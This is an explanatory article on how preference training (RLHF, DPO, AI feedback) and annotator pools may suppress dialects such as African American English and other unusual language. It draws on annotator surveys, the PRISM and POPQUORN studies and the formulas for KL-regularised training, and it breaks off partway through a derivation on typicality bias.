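# How Annotator Preferences in RLHF Can Filter Out Unusual Language

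## What is preference training, and what is linguistic deviation?

In preference training, developers tune a chatbot's language model on judgements of which answers are better. Companies pay people called annotators to compare or rate the model's answers or, increasingly, use other language models as judges. Linguistic deviation is language that departs from an expected standard, such as the grammar of a dialect, an odd turn of phrase or a poet's deliberate rule-breaking. Some writers on language and AI argue that preference training filters out such language because the judges share a preference for ordinary standard prose.

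Someone might ask, "Why do my glasses fog up when I come indoors?" One answer might be, "Your lenses are cold from being outside, so water vapour in the warm indoor air condenses on them." Another might be, "Your lenses cold from being outside. Air indoors be warm and damp, so the water in it turn to drops soon as it touch the glass." Both answer the question with the same physics. The second is in African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. If annotators choose the standard English answer a little more often, in this pair and thousands like it, and developers tune a model on those choices, the model may become less likely to write in African American English.

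### The training pipeline

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. A base model continues a text in the same style, including its dialect, to the extent that its training data contained that dialect.

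In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and example answers from about 40 contractors to fine-tune InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later chatbots. A model trained this way picks up the contractors' English along with their answers, so its language can narrow before anyone compares its outputs.

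The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and annotators rank them. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields six to 36 pairs per prompt, each with a winner and a loser. If several annotators judge the same pair, the developers have to combine their votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a design decision in which a pipeline can keep either the majority verdict alone or the percentage of votes each answer received. If it keeps only the majority verdict, a six-to-four vote is recorded the same way as a ten-to-zero vote.

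The pairs serve to train a reward model, a language model that developers have refitted to output a single number, its prediction of how much annotators would like an answer. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the reward, or score, of answer A. exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Equal rewards give each answer an even chance of being preferred, a difference of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 60 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88 per cent.

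Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until the annotators' recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. If annotators pick the standard answer about the foggy glasses 60% of the time, and do the same in similar pairs, a well-fitted reward model will score the standard wording about 0.4 higher. This difference doesn't show why the annotators preferred it. One may have found the dialect answer hard to follow and another may have thought it sounded uneducated, but their votes count equally.

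In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure takes its name from this step: reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this objective, y is an answer that the model writes to prompt x, and r(x, y) is its reward. π is the model being trained, π(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. E[ ] is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities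 diverge. If the tuned model is twice as likely as the frozen copy to write an answer, that answer's log ratio is about 0.69. Developers set β, the strength of this KL penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point even when moving away would earn more reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two main reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without some restraint the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is therefore also the only part of the formula that protects variety, including dialect. The strength of that protection depends on β. When β is low, even a small but consistent difference in reward can nearly eliminate a way of writing from the model's output.

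### Two shortcuts: DPO and AI feedback

Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shorter method with the same goal, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They showed that the reward can be written in terms of the model π that best satisfies the RLHF objective. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Training widens the gap in probability between the chosen answer and the rejected one. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, the rejected answer's by more, and that researchers do not fully understand where the lost probability goes.

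In AI feedback, a model replaces the human annotator. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed a language model pairs of answers to harmful prompts and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which one better fitted a written principle. They used the model's judgements only for harmlessness and kept human judgements for helpfulness. AI feedback has since spread well beyond harmlessness, and according to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO-style training now consist of a strong model's judgements of other models' answers. In the data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen answers came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen model. Lambert also warns that strong judge models favour long answers and answers that match their own. The preferences a current chatbot learned may therefore come from people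 or from another model that itself went through preference training.

Developers want preference training to change style. Lambert separates it from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. For example, a user might be panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm reply give much the same advice (practise a little, get some rest), and an annotator who prefers the warm one is doing the job properly. The formulas do not distinguish that choice from a choice of standard grammar over dialect grammar.

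### Dialect, style, literary invention and error

A single score can easily lump together kinds of deviation that have little in common. Dialect, for example, has rules of its own. In African American English, "she be working" means she works regularly and "she working" means she is working now, and a learner can get the difference wrong. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) describe the dialect's grammar as consistent and complex, and say that people have to ignore that grammar to call the dialect "broken English".

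Personal style belongs to one writer rather than a community. A writer may favour very long sentences or archaic words, or explain a tax form through cooking analogies, without breaking the rules of standard grammar. Literary rule-breaking is deliberate and relies on the reader to notice it. E. E. Cummings's phrase "pretty how town", for example, uses an adverb where standard English requires an adjective, and correcting it would ruin the effect. A plain error is one the writer would gladly correct if someone pointed it out.

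Dialect, mistakes and deliberate style can all produce the same words. "It touch the glass", without the final -s, is regular grammar in African American English. The same sentence is a slip in a hurried email from someone who writes standard English, and in a novel it may be the narrator's voice. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who wrote the words, for whom and with what intention, which the sentence alone seldom shows. The reward model receives the prompt together with the answer, so in principle it could learn to score the missing -s well in a story and badly in a legal notice. But it can learn this only from annotators who made that distinction themselves, in comparisons where it came up.

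### Standard language ideology

Annotators may lean the same way on the foggy glasses because of standard language ideology, the belief that one variety of a language is inherently more correct than the others. Sociolinguists, who study language in its social setting, described this belief long before chatbots existed. Smith and colleagues quote a definition of it as a "bias toward an abstracted, idealized, and homogeneous spoken language". On their account, the standard is "abstracted" because no real community speaks it, and people can define it only by contrast with the speech of marginalised groups. They add that all varieties are equally capable of expression, and that a standard gets its prestige from its association with people in power.

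The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green called this belief the "myth of the standard language". *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) explains that the myth presents the standard as neutral, intelligible to everyone and suitable for every occasion, which makes every other variety look like a departure that needs justifying. Ugwuanyi also draws on James Milroy and Lesley Milroy, who argued that political and economic interests, along with beliefs about what language ought to be, drive standardization, and that it does not happen naturally.

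The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described how such a belief takes hold among the people it disadvantages. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026) summarizes his account of "legitimate language" as the variety of the dominant groups, which academies codify, schools enforce, and people come to mistake for naturally proper speech. Bourdieu wrote of a "linguistic market" in which speakers of other varieties feel that their own speech is deficient and must acquire the legitimate form to gain standing. If this is right, an annotator who speaks a dialect at home may still mark it down at work, and hiring annotators from more backgrounds would not by itself produce more varied judgements.

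Annotators who choose standard English need not be doing so for ideological reasons, though. Standard wording may be easier for a wide readership, and someone drafting a job application usually needs it, whatever they think of its prestige. Ugwuanyi argues that RLHF promotes standard norms because companies typically instruct annotators to prioritise correctness, accuracy and consistency. That is plausible, but an instruction to prioritise accuracy gives annotators no reason to reject the dialect answer about condensation. An experiment could test whether they reject it anyway.

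### The claim as a chain

The claim that preference training filters out unusual language, which Hua and Raley put most fully, joins five statements:

1. The pool of annotators is narrow, meaning much less varied than the people who use the model.
2. The members of the pool share linguistic preferences, and these favour standard or familiar wording.
3. Training amplifies those preferences.
4. The model's answers lose variety as a result.
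5. Helpfulness and safety did not require the loss.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The InstructGPT paper offers early support for a narrow pool of annotators. In it, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. But forty annotators may disagree about style, or may barely notice it when one answer is right and the other wrong. A very mixed pool could also share a preference for standard language, for the reasons Bourdieu gave.

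Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might have, and how much a narrow pool of annotators matters depends on the role. Annotators may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They then pass on the designers' taste in language, and any complaint should go to the designers. Annotators may instead provide evidence about which answer is better, in which case a speaker of African American English gives better evidence about the dialect answer than someone who has never heard the dialect. Or they may have authority because they represent the public, which a narrow pool cannot claim to do.

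Whether annotators prefer standard wording and how much training amplifies that preference are separate questions. If the preference is real but weak, a strong KL penalty could keep the model's language close to where it started. A loss of variety in the finished model also doesn't prove that the annotators caused it. The base model's training data may have contained little dialect, or the example answers in supervised fine-tuning may have set the style first. In either case, different annotators would have changed little.

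The statement about helpfulness and safety involves a value judgement as well as measurement, and users may disagree with the critics. Smith and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used "mainstream" or "standard" English to those that used African American English. Those speakers may find a chatbot more helpful if it answers in standard English by default. Their preference does not settle whether a model should lose the ability to write in African American English when a user asks for it.

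## Who supplies the preferences, and do different annotators prefer different language?

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published surveys of the annotators whose preferences helped train two early assistants. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. The rest came from seven other countries, including Albania, Brazil and Zimbabwe.

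For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited American workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and added some freelancers from Upwork. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic later kept a regular group of around 30 and had a wider group of Mechanical Turk workers mostly try to provoke the model into harmful answers.

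| | OpenAI | Anthropic, regular group | Anthropic, wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Recruited from | Upwork and Scale AI | Mechanical Turk (US) and Upwork, about half each | Mechanical Turk (US) |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| University or college degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |

Whether these annotator pools were narrow depends on what one measures. OpenAI's was small but came from ten countries, and Anthropic's was mostly white and largely American. Both had a high share of graduates. Schooling may matter more than nationality for a claim about standard language, because people learn at school to treat one variety as correct. Annotators with little else in common, such as one in Manila and one in Ohio, may both have had teachers correct their essays for years.

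### Selection before the first comparison

OpenAI chose its contractors with a test. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers measured how often the applicants agreed with them, using 75% as a loose pass mark. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, and named the cultural groups whose sensitivities they felt able to judge. The test was therefore likely to exclude applicants whose taste in answers differed a lot from the researchers' before they supplied any preferences for training.

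The test may not have made the pool much more uniform, though. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. Members of the untested group agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, versus 72.6% in the tested group. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about equally often. If the test had selected people with a single taste, the tested group should have agreed more. Any narrowing probably happened earlier, when people signed up with the suppliers.

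Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges. So instead of selecting for agreement, they spot-checked the workers' own messages and kept working with the people whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. They also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce and found the quality of the data "considerably lower", though they based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

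Selecting annotators by their writing partly tests their English. A researcher who skims a message in Indian or Nigerian English can mistake an unfamiliar variety for carelessness. Low effort or weak English would explain the poor results equally well, and a spot-check cannot show which cause is responsible. If unfamiliar English did count against some workers, the choice of annotators introduced a preference for standard English into the data before anyone compared two answers.

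The workers who remained only partly shared the researchers' taste. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on roughly 63% of about 320 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Another of Anthropic's filters may have protected unusual wording. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison at the weakest setting. If a worker thought the two answers about foggy glasses were equally good and chose the standard English one with the weakest preference, that choice would not have been used to train the reward model. A worker who strongly disliked the dialect would still have influenced the model, with the same weight as one who strongly disliked a factual error, because the researchers ignored strength of preference among the comparisons they kept.

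### AI judges as annotators

The annotator pools of 2022 are no longer current, and few datasets describe their annotators in as much detail. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists missing information about annotators among the main gaps in existing preference data. The problem predates chatbots. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which came with detailed information about the annotators. A developer who trains on a public dataset often can't find out who made the choices in it.

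Much recent preference data comes from AI feedback, and a single model is in one sense the narrowest possible pool of annotators. When many people label the data, their different habits partly cancel out, but a model applies the same habits to every pair, however many it labels. This makes the bias towards long answers that Lambert warned about more serious, because there are no annotators with the opposite preference to offset it.

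However, the model was trained on text in far more varieties of English than any one contractor could read. A developer can also instruct it to disregard dialect, but would need to test whether it does.

AI judges can also differ in which social groups their judgements most resemble. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), researchers compared models with human annotators on content moderation, which means deciding which posts break a site's rules. They built a numerical profile of each model's judgements, measured how close each person's profile was to it, and calculated what share of each of ten social groups fell in the closest quarter of annotators. On one dataset, the groups closest to the model changed from one model to the next. A developer who swaps one judge for another may therefore unknowingly change whose judgements the data resemble. However, content moderation is very different from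 judging prose style, and a test of style would need pairs of answers with the same content in different wording.

### Preferences across 75 countries

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, a large dataset meant to record who prefers what. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including groups matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models, writing the opening prompts themselves. Some conversations could be about anything. For others, the researchers asked participants to choose a topic that touched on their values or that people around them disagreed about.

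Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good. The researchers asked the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings.

Model rankings varied by region. Compared with its overall rank, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, the smallest Llama 2 model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is noise, because random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. Participants also raised different topics, and a model may be better on one topic than another. Women and non-binary participants, for example, raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues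 more often than men did. But Kirk and colleagues found that even when people of different backgrounds wrote nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", they rated the answers differently.

A model's rank depends on its facts, opinions, manners and prose. To separate some of these, Kirk and colleagues tested whether surface features of the answers predicted their scores. Participants gave higher scores to answers that were longer, contained numbered points or ended with a question. They gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. This is some evidence against the view that style drives ratings, but the features were mostly formatting and refusals, and the 50-word limit left little room for length to affect scores.

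Before talking to any model, participants in the survey rated how important various qualities were. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with widely scattered ratings. So participants from 75 countries largely agreed that fluency matters, but they may not have meant the same thing by it. Participants from Lagos and London could both rate fluency at 88 and then disagree over whether a particular sentence is fluent. They could also have learned the same standard at school.

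Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a narrow group chooses a model for everyone. They drew 100 people at random from a group, found the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. They repeated this many times for men, for white participants, for people aged 45 and over, and for mixed samples. People outside the choosing group were generally less satisfied. In the American data, though, the models chosen by samples of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by mixed samples of the same size, but left non-white participants worse off, which a developer looking only at average satisfaction would miss.

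PRISM's participants are less diverse than chatbot users worldwide. They all speak English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

### One dataset, two conclusions

Pei and Jurgens tested whether annotators' backgrounds affect their judgements on ordinary language tasks. To build their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited 1,484 people from Prolific, a site for research participants, in samples that matched the American population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from one to five.

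Pei and Jurgens found that offensiveness ratings of the same comments differed by annotators' race and age, and concluded that annotators are not interchangeable. Black participants rated the comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than people aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ reliably.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings and reached a different result. They tested hundreds of possible influences at once, including features of the comments, characteristics of the annotators and combinations of the two. They kept an effect only if its 90% credible interval, the range that holds the true value with 90% probability under the model, excluded zero. Seven effects met this test, and none of them was an annotator characteristic on its own. Five were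 linguistic features, such as hateful words, negative sentiment and mentions of nationalities or religious groups. The other two combined an annotator characteristic with a feature of the comment. Older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words, and men and women differed on comments that named particular people.

The main reason for the disagreement is a single term in the statistical model. In simplified form, the two analyses were:

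Pei and Jurgens: rating = comment + group + error

Maurer and colleagues: rating = comment + group + annotator + error

The extra term gives every annotator a personal baseline, because some people are harsh and rate everything a point higher, while others are lenient. Without this term, the model treats 50 ratings from one harsh person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. If a sample includes a few harsh people of one race, the group looks harsher than it is, and the results look more certain than they should.

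Maurer and colleagues checked this by running a simple regression with and without the annotator term. The gap between Black and Asian participants barely changed, from 0.183 to 0.187 points, but its standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off, grew from 0.045 to 0.160. With the larger error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both no difference and a half-point difference on a five-point scale. The best single estimate is still 0.187 points, but 262 people are too few to be confident in it.

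The size of the change also gives a rough idea of how much individuals matter. When each person gives m ratings, ignoring personal baselines makes the standard error too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from personal baselines, after the comment and the demographic groups have explained what they can. With 50 ratings each and a factor of about 3.6, ρ comes to about 0.24. So roughly a quarter of the leftover variation came from differences between individuals that gender, race, age and education did not explain.

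*Beyond Demographics* (2025), which studies how to predict individuals' judgments of a text, also reports no relevant association between those judgments and annotators' backgrounds. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that when people annotated English and Spanish tweets, differences between groups of annotators mattered less than the content of the tweets. If this holds for preferences between answers, a company that balanced its annotators by age, sex and race would still miss much of the variety in people's preferences.

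Maurer and colleagues saw a version of this problem in another dataset, in which 4,309 people from several countries rated comments for toxicity. They split the annotators at random into two groups with similar demographics and analysed each group separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both groups. A company that replaced its annotators with demographically similar people might therefore get somewhat different judgements.

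### Groups compared on language itself

Offensiveness depends heavily on what a comment means, and someone can be easily offended without caring about grammar. In another POPQUORN task, which is closer to language form, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails, some original and some rewritten. Black participants rated the same email 0.19 points more polite than Asian participants did. College graduates rated it 0.15 points less polite than people who had finished only high school. Most older groups found the emails more polite than the youngest group did.

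Pei and Jurgens used the same kind of model here, without personal baselines, so these differences are also less certain than they look. If the standard errors were too small by the same factor as in the offensiveness task, the gap between Black and Asian participants would no longer be clearly different from zero. The gap for college graduates would still be about 2.6 standard errors, above the usual threshold of about two, while the slightly smaller gap for people with graduate degrees would fall just short. This calculation is rough, since people may vary more or less in their sense of politeness than in their sense of offence. But it fits the suspicion that education is the most important background characteristic to check, and both companies' pools included many highly educated people.

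The rewritten emails came from a third task, in which 257 people revised emails to sound more polite at work. Their versions had 26% more words. Automatic classifiers rated them 27% more polite and 88% more formal, but the two percentages came from different classifiers and can't be compared. People also tend to write work emails formally. Still, people in a sample matched to the American population used more formal language when asked only to be more polite. A varied group can therefore share a linguistic habit, and the claim about preference training depends on that.

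Reactions to dialect may depend more on attitudes than on the demographics that recruiters usually balance. Maurer and colleagues report that Sap and colleagues (2022) found more conservative annotators rated text in African American English as more toxic, and anti-Black statements as less toxic, than other annotators did. The study directly compares groups' reactions to a variety of English, but it measured toxicity ratings rather than preferences between two helpful answers.

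Chance in how comments are assigned to annotators can also skew the ratings of non-standard language. In a dataset of hate speech ratings, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators gave lower ratings to comments with many slang words, misspellings or characters from other scripts. They traced this effect to how the comments were assigned. By chance, more Hindu annotators had received those comments, and they tended to see them as not hateful. Chance favoured unusual language in this case, but in preference data, one annotator who dislikes slang and happens to receive most of it could have the opposite effect.

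A smaller study, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), compared people by first language. Its 57 participants made 684 judgements on pairs of answers to hostile prompts, in which one answer was a safer version of the other. They chose the safer one 66.8% of the time. Speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer it, and speakers of "Latin-based" languages (the study's term) were 30% less likely. However, neither language nor location had a statistically significant effect overall, and with so few people in each group, a handful of unusual participants could produce gaps of this size.

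A better test of whether annotators prefer standard wording would follow the foggy glasses example, using pairs of answers that contain the same facts and differ only in dialect or style. The annotators should include people who use that dialect and people who do not. Each person should judge many pairs, and the analysis should account for each person's baseline. PRISM has the necessary range of people, and POPQUORN has politeness ratings, but neither keeps the content fixed while changing the variety of English.

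### What consistency and agreement mean

An annotator may not even agree with their own earlier rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for cases where one participant rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person rated a simple greeting and the model's routine reply three times, giving scores of 10, 50 and 100.

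The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

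Wording alone could change a judgement. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, one person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls 100 and a similar request in different technical language 0. Across prompt pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

This matters for dialect and style. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, most annotators probably have a real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. When two answers contain the same facts, as with the foggy glasses, annotators have little besides the wording to base a preference on. An annotator who has never thought about the wording still has to choose an answer. That choice may reflect a mild habit or the order in which the answers appeared, but the reward model receives it in the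 same form as a firm conviction.

Inconsistency does not average out, either. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the result shows that filtering annotators for reliability can also filter them by opinion, in this case by removing the more permissive ones.

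A company could not have used a survey to predict who those judges were, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also studied harm ratings, so the 18.6% figure cannot be applied to preferences about prose.

Agreement between annotators is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a fraction p of the pool prefers answer A to answer B. Two annotators chosen at random, judging independently, will agree with probability

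p² + (1 − p)²

The tested contractors at OpenAI agreed 72.6% of the time, but this rate doesn't show whether some of them had consistently different tastes. Leaving ties aside, they would agree this often if every pair of answers split the pool about 84 to 16. The minority could then be the same people each time, with a taste that training ignores. The rate would also be the same if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, in which case there would be no minority taste to ignore.

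Very high agreement can have several causes too. If one answer blamed condensation for the foggy glasses and another blamed dust, nearly everyone would choose condensation because it is correct. If nearly everyone chose the standard English answer over the dialect answer, correctness could not be the reason, since both are right. The annotators might all have had similar schooling, or they might be using a shortcut, such as choosing whichever answer looks more like a textbook. Bai and colleagues noticed such a shortcut among their workers, who often preferred answers with broken web links, although a single click would have exposed them. Typicality bias, a liking for familiar text, would raise agreement in the same way.

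Developers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If they gave the same two answers to people who grew up speaking African American English and agreement fell, the original pool was probably too uniform. If they added a physics error to the standard answer and annotators still chose it, the annotators were judging by appearance.

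## How can a small shared preference remove a way of writing?

If annotators choose one wording slightly more often than another, training at the settings developers usually choose can make the less popular wording almost disappear, rather than teaching the model to use the two in the same proportions as the annotators' choices. The size of the effect follows from the RLHF objective, whose optimal solution has an exact formula.

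### The formula for the best model

For a single prompt, the objective is E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Consider a model π* that starts from π₀ and makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(x, y) and putting the result into the objective gives

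β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π, the model being trained. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when π equals π*. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula, so it also describes the ideal result of DPO.

Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z(x):

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

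GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if annotators choose A over B a fraction p of the time, the reward gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). The ratio is then

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

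So training takes the annotators' odds, raises them to the power 1/β, and multiplies the starting model's odds by the result.

### A 52.4% preference

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to use either of two phrasings, and annotators choose the first 52.4% of the time, a margin taken from an experiment on words such as "delve". The reward gap is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. At β = 1, the trained model uses the favoured phrasing 52.4% of the time, matching the annotators' preference. This rises to about 72% at β = 0.1 and about 87% at β = 0.05.

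These settings are realistic, since *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the less popular phrasing would appear about once in 15,000 answers. The table shows how often the trained model uses the favoured phrasing for three strengths of preference, again assuming it used both phrasings equally often before training.

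| β | 52.4% of choices favour it | 60% favour it | 82% favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 60% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Slocum and colleagues apply this result to synonyms, arguing that the ideal RLHF model will choose one of two words nearly all the time even when a person has no strong preference between them. This requires at least a slight preference, because with an exact 50–50 split the rewards are equal and the trained model keeps the starting model's proportions at any β. With a 52.4% preference, the claim is right at β = 0.01 but too strong at β = 0.1.

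RLHF can remove a dialect more easily than a single synonym, because a dialect answer usually differs from a standard one in several places. Suppose an answer has five dialect features, each of which annotators dislike only slightly. If each feature lowers the reward by 0.096 and these reductions add up, annotators would choose the standard answer about 62% of the time. At β = 0.1, a model that began with an even split would write the standard answer about 99% of the time after training.

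Amplification can also be useful. If 80% of annotators say that condensation fogs the glasses and 20% choose dust, a chatbot should not give dust as the cause in a fifth of its answers. Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority helps when disagreement comes from random error, since it works much like a majority vote. But the formula amplifies a majority's preference against dialect grammar just as strongly.

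### A representative pool with the same result

Real pools contain people with different tastes. Imagine that 90% of annotators choose the standard phrasing nine times in ten, while the other 10% choose the dialect phrasing nine times in ten. The standard phrasing wins

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82% of comparisons. From an even start at β = 0.5, which is a much stronger penalty than usual, the trained model writes the standard phrasing about 95% of the time. At β = 0.1, the dialect phrasing appears about once in 3.8 million answers.

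The same loss would occur even if the pool of annotators were representative, as it would be if exactly 10% of the model's users preferred the dialect phrasing. The phrasing is lost because training combines everyone's choices into one reward and then amplifies the majority's lead.

A narrow annotator pool is a separate cause, and its importance depends on who is missing. Leaving out the 10% minority altogether would raise the standard phrasing's share at β = 0.5 from 95% to about 99%. If half of all users preferred the dialect phrasing but only a tenth of annotators did, the narrow pool would explain the whole loss, because a representative pool would split its choices evenly and training would not change how often each phrasing appears. If only a minority of users preferred the dialect phrasing, recruiting more of them would help less. Tripling their share of the pool to 30% would still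 leave the standard phrasing with more than 99.8% of answers at β = 0.1.

### Typicality bias

Annotators might also share a preference without sharing a background. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people come to like what they have seen often and tend to judge statements that are easy to process as truer and better. Annotators drawn evenly from every country and class could still have this bias, so it is the main alternative to the explanation based on narrow annotator pools.

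Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two main parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the answer does its job, and log π₀(y | x) measures how predictable it is to a base model. The number α gives the strength of typicality bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when annotators compare two answers. Putting this reward into the formula for π* turns exp(α · log π₀ / β) into π₀ raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains one factor of π₀, so the result is

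π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

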